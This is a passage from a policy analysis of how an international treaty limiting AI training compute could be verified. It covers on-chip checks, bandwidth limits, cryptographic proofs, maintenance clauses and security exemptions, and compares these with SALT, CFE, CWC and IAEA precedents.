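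*Zero-knowledge proofs*, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the data used, could eventually make such a building less necessary. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a particular model produced an output, proofs that every step of a training run was correct, and proofs of some narrower property of the training. One proof of the narrower kind shows that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor, and the computing it requires does not grow with the length of the run. It would be of little use for enforcing a FLOP limit, because it shows how well the model performs, not how much computing went into training it.

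### Three designs

The Oxford design, the six-layer proposal and Article VII of the MIRI draft use many of the same tools but rely on them differently.

| | Harack and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | MIRI draft, Article VII |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would check | Rules on computing in large and small data centres | Rules on models, data and code where thousands of chips run for months | That clusters above 16 H100-equivalents do no prohibited training |
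| Main evidence | Commitments produced by chips or network equipment, tested in a neutral data centre | Three technical layers: on-chip features, network taps and analogue sensors such as power meters | Any mix of inspectors, cameras, sensors, on-chip mechanisms, declarations and re-running |
| Role of people | A parallel check, too unreliable to carry an agreement alone | Three further layers: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work | Inspectors on site from the start |
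| While the technology is immature | A few years of serious development | Layers based on people come first | Continuous inspection, or chips switched off |

Harack and colleagues treat informants as a supplement, while Baker and colleagues think a full version of any of their six layers, including a whistleblower programme, could verify compliance alone. But Baker and colleagues also describe the effectiveness of such programmes as unclear, because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. That seems a good reason to side with Harack and colleagues. Informants are the quickest option to set up, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection as one of four routes to verification, alongside audits, software and hardware.

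Unlike the other two, Article VII is a legal clause. The Technical Body decides how the continuous on-site verification in Paragraph 1 works, and it can update the methods. A party that agreed to inspectors and cameras might later have to accept network taps. This flexibility is sensible for a technology that changes every year, but a government must consent to inspections without knowing what they may later involve. Only the United States and China could veto a method.

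Paragraph 3 shifts the burden of proof to the party with the chips. If the Technical Body finds that its methods cannot give enough assurance about some chips, the party must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved methods must keep confirming that they are off. If B cut a sensor feed, A would not have to show that B had trained anything. B would lose the use of its chips until the Technical Body was satisfied again, so it would have a strong reason to keep the sensor working.

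### Checks built into the chip

An AI chip could record its own work. Some chips already have a feature called *confidential computing*, which keeps data encrypted even from the machine's owner and can produce a signed statement of which software is running. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes a start-up, Lucid Computing, that is building software on this principle. The software would report only a yes or no on whether a chip is running a given model or being used for training.

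Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error of any method. But these features require outsiders to trust the manufacturer, because, as Harack and colleagues explain, nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China would have to believe that Nvidia had put nothing else in its chips, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei.

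The on-chip mechanisms in Article VII, paragraph 1 may include a remote switch that lets the Executive Council disable chips if it cannot verify compliance. A state that accepts such a switch has to trust the people who control it and risks someone else breaking into it. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any use of a verification tool that can also enforce the rules. Leaving out the switch would probably make on-chip checks easier for states to accept, and inspectors could still turn machines off by hand.

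Researchers disagree about how soon any of this could work. Harack and colleagues think work could start quickly with the confidential computing already built into chips, but they expect new on-chip features to take several years to reach a meaningful share of all chips. Scher and colleagues think today's chips probably contain security flaws that owners could exploit. They use an outside estimate of two to five years for features that could withstand a capable state, and hope that engineers could retrofit tracked chips in one or two years.

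The duties here are to leave the feature on, install security updates the parties have agreed on, and not modify the chip. A non-interference clause written for satellites may not protect a function inside a chip that B owns, so the agreement should name such functions.

### Limits on cables, speed and precision

Under paragraph 4 of Article VII, the Technical Body could also restrict how chips operate. The most developed idea is to limit the bandwidth between chips, the amount of data they can exchange each second. Scher and colleagues argue that training with 2025 methods needs much more bandwidth than inference does.

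As a simplified example, suppose servers training a model of 100 billion parameters exchange 200 gigabytes of adjustments after each step, and the run takes 50,000 steps.

- At 400 gigabits per second: 4 seconds per exchange, or about 2.3 days in total
- At 1 gigabit per second: about 27 minutes per exchange, or about 2.5 years in total

A server answering a user sends only text, a few bytes per word, so the slow connection would hardly affect it. Large models often need several chips to produce an answer, but those chips can sit in the same server and keep their fast internal links.

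This method lets inspectors look at cables and network cards without learning anything about the model. B would have a duty to leave the slower equipment in place and add no other connections.

Bandwidth limits work only as long as training needs so much communication. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to train large models across separate data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, slow cables will do little to prevent such training. Scher and colleagues try to protect the method by restricting research on distributed training, but this is the part of their draft that is hardest to enforce. Bandwidth limits therefore look like a temporary measure for use while better instruments are under development.

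Paragraph 4 also allows limits on chip speed and numerical precision. Many scientific simulations use 64-bit arithmetic, whereas AI mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. A facility restricted to high precision could therefore still model the weather but would train AI slowly. A speed limit is less selective because it slows permitted work too.

### What had been built and tested by late 2026

Kimpson and colleagues measured power use in real tests, though on one older type of chip. The most detailed figures for cryptographic proofs come from FlashProve, a system for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. The AI company Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released it in early November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model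 from Meta. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) was 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in about 17 seconds.

Producing the proofs took much more computing. The overhead per chip was about 72 times the normal work, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. If the lower figure applied to B's 9,000 inference chips, proving all their work would take about 650,000 more chips. Proving a random 0.1% of the work would take about 650 more, so this method also depends on sampling.

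FlashProve does not fit ordinary services well either. It uses a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers checked 192 replies from a conventional version against the whole-number version, and none matched the latter's preferred choice at every position. B would have to run the whole-number version for its customers or accept looser checks. The published code is an unmaintained research prototype. In a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help to verify limits on the pace of AI development. But FlashProve covers only inference, so it cannot show that no training took place.

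*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only randomly chosen parts of a model's calculation, for models from the small GPT-2 up to 70 billion parameters. It notes that a committed record can still contain invalid work outside the parts checked. A larger sample narrows this gap, unlike the gap left by unrecorded computing.

For a sense of what would be good enough, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets three thresholds, any one of which might let inspectors slow training substantially by confirming that chips only run inference:

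- proof that declared work occupies more than 95% of the chips' computing or memory
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes
- re-running outputs so strictly that less than 0.01% of their capacity could carry hidden data

Its author knew of no prototype that reached any of these thresholds. Kimpson and colleagues' best result leaves 5.9% unexplained, which looks close to the first threshold, but it depends on conditions an inspector might not get. Even 5% of B's facility is 500 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP every 23 days.

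Verification hardware is less developed than the software. Amodo, a British engineering company, is developing equipment for re-running workloads and other checks. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI. In May, the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers working on confidential computing, re-running, sensors and proofs. None of this is a public trial in which one team runs a sealed, fully instrumented facility while another tries to deceive it. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and adversarial testing of this kind.

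### The 6% claim

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (November 2026), Lifland proposes starting with companies instead of treaties. AI companies would regularly publish how they divide their computing between research and customers, and outside auditors would check the figures. He argues that nearly any limit short of switching off the chips needs these audited disclosures, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on computing that nobody monitors.

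In the procedure that Dean and Larsen (2026) describe in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a company logs each computing job's user, chip type, running time and data, along with any other jobs that job started. AI systems and staff then sort the jobs by whether they help to make AI more capable. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those it has classed as harmless. Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version could not verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to misreport. They argue that with additional measures, the error could stay at about 6% even under that pressure.

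Dean and Larsen's 6% is an estimate of how far an audited account of a whole company's computing could be wrong, and nobody has tested it on a working company. The account partly depends on judging what each project is for, and Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary between purposes is hard to define. Kimpson and colleagues' 0.059 is nearly the same number, but it measures how much computing a power record fails to exclude on particular chips.

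An error of 6% would be small enough for the use the paper proposes. In the paper's example, research on capabilities falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, a change an auditor could easily see. The same error would be far too large for checking compliance with the MIRI draft. In a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 chips, enough for about five runs a day at the draft's upper limit.

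### Duties for instruments that do not exist yet

*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The data centres could reopen once better tools were available. This conclusion matches Article VII and is probably right for strict limits. A looser agreement could begin with declarations, chip counts, seals and cameras, though these would leave more uncertainty about what the chips are doing.

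A duty not to impede verification would have to protect equipment that engineers have not finished designing. A list of named devices would soon be out of date. A clause covering any instrument or record the Technical Body has approved would last longer, provided each approval states what the operator must do, such as keeping the device powered, sending all traffic past it and storing the data for a set period. Paragraph 6 of Article VII obliges parties to support the development of better methods, but it leaves the details to an annex that nobody has written. Until that annex exists, a government could meet every duty towards the existing sensors and still refuse to let anyone test their replacements in its data centres.

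## How can routine maintenance be told apart from obstruction?

A treaty can largely avoid having to tell maintenance from obstruction. If the inspected state must switch off any chips that lose their monitoring, or allow them to be monitored with a spare instrument, the other side no longer needs to know why the sensor stopped. Arms control treaties instead exempted ordinary work and left the parties to argue over what was ordinary. This worked tolerably for missile silos, which change slowly, but a large group of chips can finish a banned training run during a short repair and look the same afterwards.

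### "Current" practices and "normal" ones

Under the last sentence of the concealment paragraph in the 1972 Interim Agreement, neither side had to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". The ABM Treaty has the same sentence in the copy at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library. "Current" most naturally means what each side was doing when it signed, so a shipyard that started covering its submarines two years later could not rely on the exemption. To apply this test, the other side needs evidence of the earlier practice, such as old satellite photographs.

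Even with a fixed date, parties can disagree about whether a practice has changed, because the answer depends on how they describe the earlier practice. Suppose a crew covered its repairs with small tents in 1972 and uses large ones in 1974. The large tents continue the earlier practice if it is described as covering repairs, but depart from it if it is described as using small tents.

The CFE Treaty, which limited conventional weapons in Europe, exempts "cover or concealment practices associated with normal personnel training, maintenance or operations" (Article XV; FCDO, 1993). The exemption isn't limited to practices in use at a particular date, so an army may change how it works without asking anyone. That suits tanks, because they move around and their crews practise camouflage. But an army that begins covering its tanks every day can claim a few years later that this is normal, and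 the treaty sets no test for "normal". Other states can raise the question in the treaty's Joint Consultative Group, but the group acts only by consensus, so the army's own government can block a decision.

SALT II shows how drafters can define "routine". The treaty limited the number of strategic weapons each side could have under construction to what a "normal construction schedule" would produce. An understanding in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* defines such a schedule as one consistent with each party's past or present practices. Another understanding, on making different types of launcher distinguishable, exempts programmes under way on the date of signature, which is a clearer test than whether a programme is "current".

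The CFE Treaty also sets a numerical limit for maintenance in its rules on bridge-layers, which are tanks that carry and lay bridges. States had to keep their surplus bridge-layers in declared storage sites. To remove any, a state normally had to give 42 days' notice, explain the purpose and return them within 42 days. For maintenance or modification, it could remove up to 10% of a site's bridge-layers or ten, whichever was less, without that notice or deadline. After a flood, it could remove them immediately and notify the other states at the same time.

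Under this rule, nobody has to decide whether six bridge-layers in a workshop is a normal number. A site with 60 can send out six, but a site with 200 can send out only ten, because the allowance is capped at ten however large the site is. A cap matters even more for chips.

### The shelters over the Minuteman silos

The best-documented dispute over maintenance concerned the silos of the American Minuteman missile. The work itself was lawful, because Article IV in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement* let both sides modernise their missiles and launchers. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) reprints the official American account, a State Department report of July 1979.

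From 1962 to 1972, American crews used shelters of 300 or 700 square feet (28 or 65 square metres) to protect missile silos from the weather during work. In 1973, while modernising the silos and strengthening them against attack, they switched to prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet (250 square metres). Between four and twelve silos had one at any time, and each shelter stayed up for ten days to four weeks, depending on the weather.

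The Soviet Union complained that the United States' use of shelters over missile silos could amount to deliberate concealment and should stop. The United States replied that the shelters were only for protection from the weather and therefore complied with the agreement. In early 1977, after both governments confirmed that neither should use silo shelters that impede verification, the United States made its shelters almost 50% smaller. The Soviet Union said they still impeded verification. The United States answered that it had always complied and needed to do nothing more.

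In November 1978, during the SALT II negotiations, the Soviet side raised the shelters again, worried that they made it harder to distinguish silos for the Minuteman II, which carried one warhead, from those for the Minuteman III, which could carry several. The United States offered to give the shelters up and stopped using them in May 1979. The two sides then recorded in SALT II that neither would cover silos with shelters that impeded verification by national technical means (NTM).

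The United States defended the silo shelters by pointing to their purpose. A defence based on "current" practices would have been weaker, because the new shelters had almost four times the area of the largest earlier ones, and about twice that area even after their size was cut. Both governments may well have been right about the facts, since a roof can keep snow out of a silo and hide it from a satellite at the same time. The dispute could end without either government admitting a breach, but settling it took years and a new treaty.

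The United States had 1,000 Minuteman silos, so twelve shelters hid only 1.2% of them at once. However, if crews moved each shelter to another silo as soon as they finished, they could cover between about 50 and 440 silos in a year. Even if a state may cover only a few sites at once, it can therefore hide a large share of them over time.

In early 1977 it was the United States that complained, this time about a large net over a Soviet test silo, which it said could hide an increase in the silo's size. The Soviet Union replied that the agreement did not apply to this work, but later removed the net. The account of both cases comes from the State Department, which had a reason to show that complaints led to results because the Senate was then considering SALT II.

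### What goes wrong in a data centre

Silo crews worked on a few sites at a time, whereas repairs in a large data centre are continuous. Meta reported in 2024 that a training job for its Llama 3 models, running on up to 16,384 H100s, stopped 466 times in 54 days. Planned work, such as firmware updates, accounted for 47 stops, and the other 419 were unexpected. Faults in the AI chips and their memory caused more than half of the unexpected stops. Even so, the cluster spent over 90% of the time on useful training.

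A rough calculation gives the number of chips that might be awaiting repair at a site with 100,000 H100s, if every unexpected stop takes one eight-chip server out of service:

- 419 ÷ 54 ≈ 7.8 stops a day on 16,384 chips
- 7.8 × 100,000 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 47 stops a day on 100,000 chips
- 47 × 8 ≈ 380 chips leaving service each day

If a repair takes one day, about 0.4% of the chips are out of use at any time, rising to about 2.7% if it takes a week. These figures probably overstate the need for repairs, because software caused some of the stops and a restart fixes many faults. But newer equipment can pack many more chips into one server (Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 has 72), so a single fault could put more of them out of use.

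Different faults affect monitoring in different ways, and each gives a dishonest operator a different excuse.

| Event | Effect on monitoring | How B could misuse it | A check that does not depend on motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed chip | Technicians break a seal and remove a server | Call working chips broken | Count them as working until inspectors see their destruction |
| Firmware update | Chips may report their work differently | Disable a reporting function | Give inspectors the new code first and test it on a few servers |
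| Rewiring | Traffic may bypass a network tap | Join chips into a larger cluster | Keep the chips off until inspectors have traced the cables |
| Cooling work | Covers and cranes block the view | Install cooling for undeclared chips | Inspect the equipment, and confirm that chips without cooling draw no power |
| Power cut | Cameras and meters may stop | Run chips on backup power without the instruments | Connect chips and instruments to the same backup supply |
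| Sensor fault | The record has a gap | Run undeclared work | Use a spare sensor or switch the chips off |

The cooling check works because chips running at full power without cooling soon overheat. If B says repairs have stopped the cooling in one hall for a week, the racks there should draw almost no electricity. High readings would show that B's account was wrong, whatever the covers outside were for.

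### Why a small percentage is too much

Given these failure rates, a treaty might reasonably let B keep 3% of its chips outside monitoring for repairs. At a site with 100,000 H100s, that would be enough for a banned training run in about four days:

- 3% of 100,000 = 3,000 chips
- 3,000 × 8.6 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP a day
- 10²⁴ ÷ (2.6 × 10²³) ≈ 3.9 days

B could complete about 94 such runs in a year. Broken chips could not complete any runs, but B would choose which chips to list, so it could repair the broken ones quickly and use the rest of the allowance for healthy chips.

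A time limit for each chip does not solve the problem. If every chip had to return to monitoring within 48 hours, B could save the half-trained model after two days, return the first 3,000 chips and continue training on another 3,000. Developers routinely save and resume training, as Meta did after each interruption. The MIRI draft forbids rotating small, undeclared groups of chips between sites to defeat monitoring, and a maintenance clause needs a similar rule for chips within declared sites.

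It is better to limit total running time, measured in *chip-days* (one H100-equivalent running for a day). Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 11,600 chip-days, whether B uses 3,000 chips for four days or all 100,000 for less than three hours. A cap in chip-days covers both cases, and B gains nothing by rotating chips.

Claims of lost time need checking too. If B falsely reported that the site had lost 10% of its computing time to faults, it could secretly use 10,000 chip-days of computing each day, enough to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. A reported stoppage should therefore match a fall in the power readings and a pause in network traffic.

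### Why counting the chips again is not enough

After a gap in monitoring, inspectors have to restore continuity of knowledge. In a nuclear store, they can count and measure the material again, and if it is all there and nobody has altered it, the gap probably did little harm. In a data centre, recounting the chips shows only that they are still in the building, not what B used them for during the gap. Past computing leaves no reliable mark on a chip, and B could have erased the files or copied the finished model elsewhere.

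Damage to a monitoring instrument can turn into a dispute about access, as happened in Iran. In June 2021 an attack that Iran blamed on Israel damaged IAEA cameras at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Iran removed the four cameras, and inspectors later found that the storage device from a destroyed one was missing. Iran did not agree to let the agency install replacements until December. A year after the attack, it removed IAEA cameras from several more sites, and the agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production. Iran was responsible for the long delay in replacing the Karaj cameras, whoever damaged them. An AI agreement should therefore set a deadline for admitting repair technicians, separate from any inquiry into the cause of a fault.

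The IAEA sometimes protects important material with two independent devices, such as a camera and a seal. The benefit for a data centre could be large. Suppose one sensor system covers all 100,000 chips and is out of order 1% of the time:

- One system: 1% of 365 days = 3.65 days, or 365,000 chip-days a year
- Two independent systems: 0.01% of 365 days ≈ 53 minutes, or about 3,650 chip-days a year

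With one system, B would have enough unmonitored time for 31 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding a second would leave too little time for even one run, assuming the two systems' faults are unrelated. The second system would add much less protection if both used the same power supply or a technician could disable both from the same room.

### A maintenance clause

A workable exemption could read:

> Maintenance that follows this Article does not breach the duties of non-interference and non-concealment, and each Party shall ensure that its operators comply with the Article. The operator shall give 14 days' notice of planned work that will interrupt monitoring, and shall report any other interruption within one hour of discovering it. The notice shall list the affected chips and instruments, the reason and the expected end date. Chips that lose their monitoring shall stop within five minutes, and their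 power cables shall remain disconnected, under seal or in view of a working camera, until monitoring resumes. Chips may keep running if an approved spare instrument or an inspector monitors them without a gap. The operator may also test a server of up to 16 H100-equivalents on its own, without a network connection. All other unmonitored running time, including the minutes before chips stop, shall not exceed 1,000 chip-days a year for each Party. The operator shall admit technicians to repair a monitoring instrument within three days, and shall complete other work by the notified date or report the delay beforehand. Within seven days of the end of the work, the operator shall provide serial numbers, power readings and photographs from before and after. Inspectors shall then recount and reseal the chips.

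The clause allows any number of broken chips as long as they are switched off, so B could have all 3,000 out of service without any loss to A. Technicians need to switch servers on to test them, but eight H100s without a network connection would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A rack of 72 newer chips would get there much faster. It exceeds the size limit, so B could test it only with monitoring in place.

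One thousand chip-days equal 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of the limit on new runs in the MIRI draft. The cap applies to a whole country because B could otherwise combine the allowances of many sites. If every sensor at the 100,000-chip site failed at once, the chips would use about 350 chip-days in the five minutes before they stopped, so the cap would allow only two such failures a year. A sensible operator would therefore install separate instruments in each hall. The cap would still allow some undeclared runs above 10²² FLOP, which the MIRI draft requires states to report, so a stricter agreement would need a lower cap or faster shutdowns.

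Proving that chips are off is easier than proving what they are doing. An H100, with its share of the server and other computing equipment, uses about 1.2 kilowatts at full load, so 3,000 of them would add about 3.6 megawatts. An inspector could miss that in the readings for a 150-megawatt site but not in readings for the racks that hold the chips, so meters should measure each rack. Disconnecting the cables is better still, because a camera or an inspector can check this without interpreting any data.

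States have used photographs to settle such questions before. After the United States dismantled a half-built missile defence site at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the Soviet Union questioned one detail. American officials reviewed the work with their Soviet counterparts and showed them photographs from before and after. This apparently resolved the matter, according to the account published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

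The committee's record also contains a useful precedent for late work. The Soviet Union had to dismantle 51 old launchers by early 1976 to compensate for new ones on submarines, but it missed the deadline for 41 of them. It admitted this before the United States raised the matter, and it explained the delay and promised to finish by 1 June. It also accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers start sea trials until then, and it kept both commitments. An AI agreement could similarly let B finish late cooling work as long as the chips that need the new cooling stay off.

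Operators will object to the cost of switching off working chips when a sensor fails. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 3,000 would cost around $94 million. Spread over four years, that is about $64,000 for each idle day, before counting lost business. Spare sensors would probably be much cheaper. A more serious objection is that A could harm B by supplying unreliable sensors. The supplier of a faulty sensor should therefore pay for the idle time, and an inspector should be sent quickly so that the chips can restart. Letting them restart without monitoring would again allow chips to run unobserved whenever a sensor failed.

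### Repairs under the MIRI draft

Paragraphs 5 to 7 of Article V in the MIRI draft already regulate much of what happens to a chip during a repair. Scher and colleagues wrote them mainly to prevent diversion, and some would need adjusting for a site where dozens of servers fail every day.

Paragraph 6 requires 14 days' notice of a planned transfer and approval from the Coalition Technical Body. The draft does not define whether carrying a server to a workshop in the same building is a transfer. If it is, and 380 chips leave service each day, about 5,300 chips, or more than 5% of the site's total, would be waiting for permission at any time. The draft should define a transfer as a move out of the monitored facility. Even then, 14 days is a long wait if a manufacturer wants a faulty server back before sending a replacement, so operators would need spares on site.

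Repairs done outside the data centre create another difficulty. Under the draft's definitions, three eight-chip H100 servers in one building form a cluster large enough to require declaration. A workshop repairing three of these servers at once would therefore have to be declared and continuously monitored. This is probably right for a large repair centre, but a small one could lose repair work to workshops inside data centres.

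**Emergencies.** Paragraph 6 lets operators move chips for safety or security reasons and report the move "as soon as practicable". The Technical Body then verifies that the move took place as reported. Servers in a flooding hall cannot wait two weeks to be moved, but "as soon as practicable" is too loose a deadline when 100,000 chips need less than three hours for a banned run. Under the CFE Treaty's stricter rule for floods, states had to notify the others at the time of the withdrawal. The model clause's one-hour limit is close to this, and operators could automate the message. Paragraph 6 also covers only moves, so it does not help with a power cut that stops the sensors.

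Parties must update the register of chips at least every 90 days. In that time, the 100,000-chip site would have more than 4,000 unexpected stops, many of which would lead technicians to replace chips or move servers. Even an honest operator's register would no longer match the racks after 89 days. Ninety days is also long enough for 3,000 unmonitored chips to complete 23 runs. The operator should therefore log each repair as it happens and use the quarterly register to check the total.

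Paragraph 7 counts broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working until the Technical Body has arranged certification of their destruction, and operators may not destroy chips without oversight. This is the draft's best rule on maintenance, because there is no advantage in calling a working chip broken. However, the paragraph also prohibits salvaging parts from this hardware without permission, and technicians often repair one server with parts from another. The Technical Body could authorise salvage inside a monitored workshop and certify destroyed chips in monthly batches.

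These rules do more to track chips than to protect the record of what the chips do. They set no limit on how long a sensor may be out of order and do not require a substitute. Article VII partly addresses this by requiring chips to be off when the Technical Body finds that its methods cannot give enough assurance, but reaching that finding could take longer than the run. The model clause would make the shutdown automatic. The Technical Body could propose the clause as a change to the safeguard protocols for Articles V and VII.

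The Technical Body would also have to decide how many repairs are normal. If it judged each party by its own past practices, as SALT II did, an operator could report frequent failures in the first year to get a higher baseline. The Technical Body should instead set a failure rate for each type of chip, based on faults that inspectors have confirmed at monitored sites, and revise the rates every year. If Huawei's chips fail more often than Nvidia's, China could then have more servers under repair without getting more unmonitored computing.

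## How far may security exemptions limit verification?

A security exemption lets a party protect secrets or sensitive sites from a verification measure. It is safe as long as inspectors can still find out whether the party is complying. A party may have good reasons to cover a screen or keep foreigners out of a room, but if it doesn't have to show compliance some other way, it can carry out a banned training run there.

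B has more to protect than obvious military secrets. Under the maintenance clause proposed earlier, B must report every failed sensor within an hour and list the affected chips. After a year of such reports, A would know how often B's equipment fails and how quickly B repairs it, and that knowledge could help A in a crisis.

### Why better monitoring can prevent an agreement

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating without giving the monitoring state too great a military advantage, and that these two requirements often conflict. For example, inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it.

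Coe and Vaynman set this out in a mathematical model, which a simplified example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose an agreement saves A and B a total of 10 units of value compared with an arms race. B could expect to gain 5 by arming in secret. The attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, in which case A finds out at once. Otherwise A finds out only if its monitoring detects the attempt. B will keep the agreement if its share of the saving, multiplied by the chance of losing that share, is at least 5:

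- chance that cheating comes to light = 0.1 + 0.9 × chance of detection
- share B needs = 5 ÷ chance that cheating comes to light

| Chance of detection | Share B needs | What remains for A |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.9 | Nothing, so no agreement is possible |
| 60% | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Suppose an agreement that lets A monitor B is worth 5 units to A when monitoring is perfect, but the monitoring also gives A military information worth 6 units in a conflict. A would gain more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it, and B, expecting this, would never let the inspectors in. If B may cover some equipment, detection might fall to 60%, the agreement's value to A to 2.2 units, and the information's value to 2. The agreement now holds, because A gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. An exemption can therefore make an agreement possible, provided that it removes a lot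 of military information and little evidence of cheating.

Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in several historical cases. In their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections never reassured the world, which contributed to the 2003 war. If this is right, an inspecting state should not treat every refusal as evidence of a secret training run.

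Earlier scholars mostly blamed domestic politics for the failure of arms control. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic politics is an obstacle only because each side refuses monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy the other side's hawks. "Only" is probably too strong, since talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, also failed over export controls.

### Separating the answer from the secret

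Mark Daley applied this argument to AI in War on the Rocks in August 2026. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance. To check the declarations, each side might want to know how many chips the other has, how they are connected and how heavily it uses them. The same data could show how fast a country can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

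*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) starts from the fact that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. Daley borrows its comparison between missile silos, which are easy to tell apart from civilian buildings, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He places AI computing between the two because a large cluster is easy to spot but can do both permitted and prohibited work.

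As a remedy, Daley proposes a requirement he calls *filterability*. Monitoring should keep the finding on compliance technically and institutionally separate from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. For example, a device in B's data centre could send A one message a week, stating only whether any run had exceeded the limit, and B could read each message before it left. A promise by A's inspectors to ignore anything else they saw would not meet the requirement.

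Daley points out that even a series of very narrow messages may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if A combines them with satellite images, power data and job advertisements. A can also store the messages and analyse them years later with better AI. Reporting at fixed intervals would hide some of the timing, but longer intervals delay the warning. If B reported once a month, 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish about 25 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP before A heard of the first.

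Daley calls it conjecture that monitoring of AI computing could be filterable against a hostile state. The checks described earlier that disclose only a result are the most promising way to make it filterable, but nobody has tested a complete system of this kind. Daley also assumes that both governments would want an agreement. A government that expected a lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to give its rival any warning.

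### What existing treaties allow

The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules on protecting secrets during a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a site suspected of a violation. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the inspected state must allow the greatest degree of access it can, but it may take measures to protect national security. The state and the inspectors negotiate the details of this *managed access*, an inspection under agreed limits that still lets inspectors determine whether the state is complying.

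The inspected state may put away papers, shroud equipment, or limit inspectors to a set number of buildings, which they choose at random. It may also limit a chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, which is close to what Daley means by filterability. If it gives less than full access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the concern by other means, and it may not use these rights to conceal a violation. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so these rules, though they look sensible, remain untested in a real dispute.

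The IAEA's Model Additional Protocol of 1997 extends inspections in countries that already accept the agency's safeguards. In the text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), a state may ask for managed access to protect safety, commercial secrets or information that could help others build nuclear weapons, but the arrangements must not prevent the agency from doing what is necessary to give "credible assurance" that there is no undeclared nuclear activity. This is stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention, because a reasonable effort by the state is not enough if it leaves the agency unable to give that assurance.

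The United States accepted a weaker version of IAEA safeguards for itself. According to the State Department's analysis in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), it may exclude any activity of direct national security significance at its "sole discretion". This did little harm, because the United States was a recognised nuclear weapon state with no obligation to accept inspections, and nobody needed them to show that it had no bomb. In an AI agreement, the United States would be one of the two countries whose compliance mattered most, so the same exclusion would remove the assurance China was bargaining for.

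The test-ban treaty's promise not to interfere, in the text published by Justice Canada, applies "without prejudice" to each state's right to protect sensitive places "not related to this Treaty". This exemption does little to weaken verification because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground, which can be detected without access to a nearby base. A data centre gives no such signal, and inspectors would visit it to learn whether its work was related to the agreement. If a state could settle that question by calling the site unrelated, it could exempt any data centre from inspection.

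American law contains the broadest power to refuse inspections. Under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, published in govinfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the President may deny a request to inspect any facility if the inspection may threaten national security. A state cannot use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty, so a refusal could be lawful under American law and still breach the Convention. If other countries copied this power for AI, a state seeking to verify compliance could not tell whether a refusal protected an intelligence database or hid a training run.

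| Rule | Who decides? | Must the state offer another way to show compliance? | How could the exemption defeat the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, managed access | The state and the inspectors negotiate | Yes, by making every reasonable effort | The state makes an effort that settles nothing |
| IAEA Model Additional Protocol | The state asks, then arranges the limits with the agency | Yes, and the limits must leave room for credible assurance | The state drags out the talks or claims that it cannot give access |
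| American version of the protocol | The United States alone | No, once it excludes an activity | The United States excludes a site that matters |
| Test-ban treaty, general rules on verification | The rules name nobody, so the state decides first | These rules do not require it | The state calls a relevant site unrelated |
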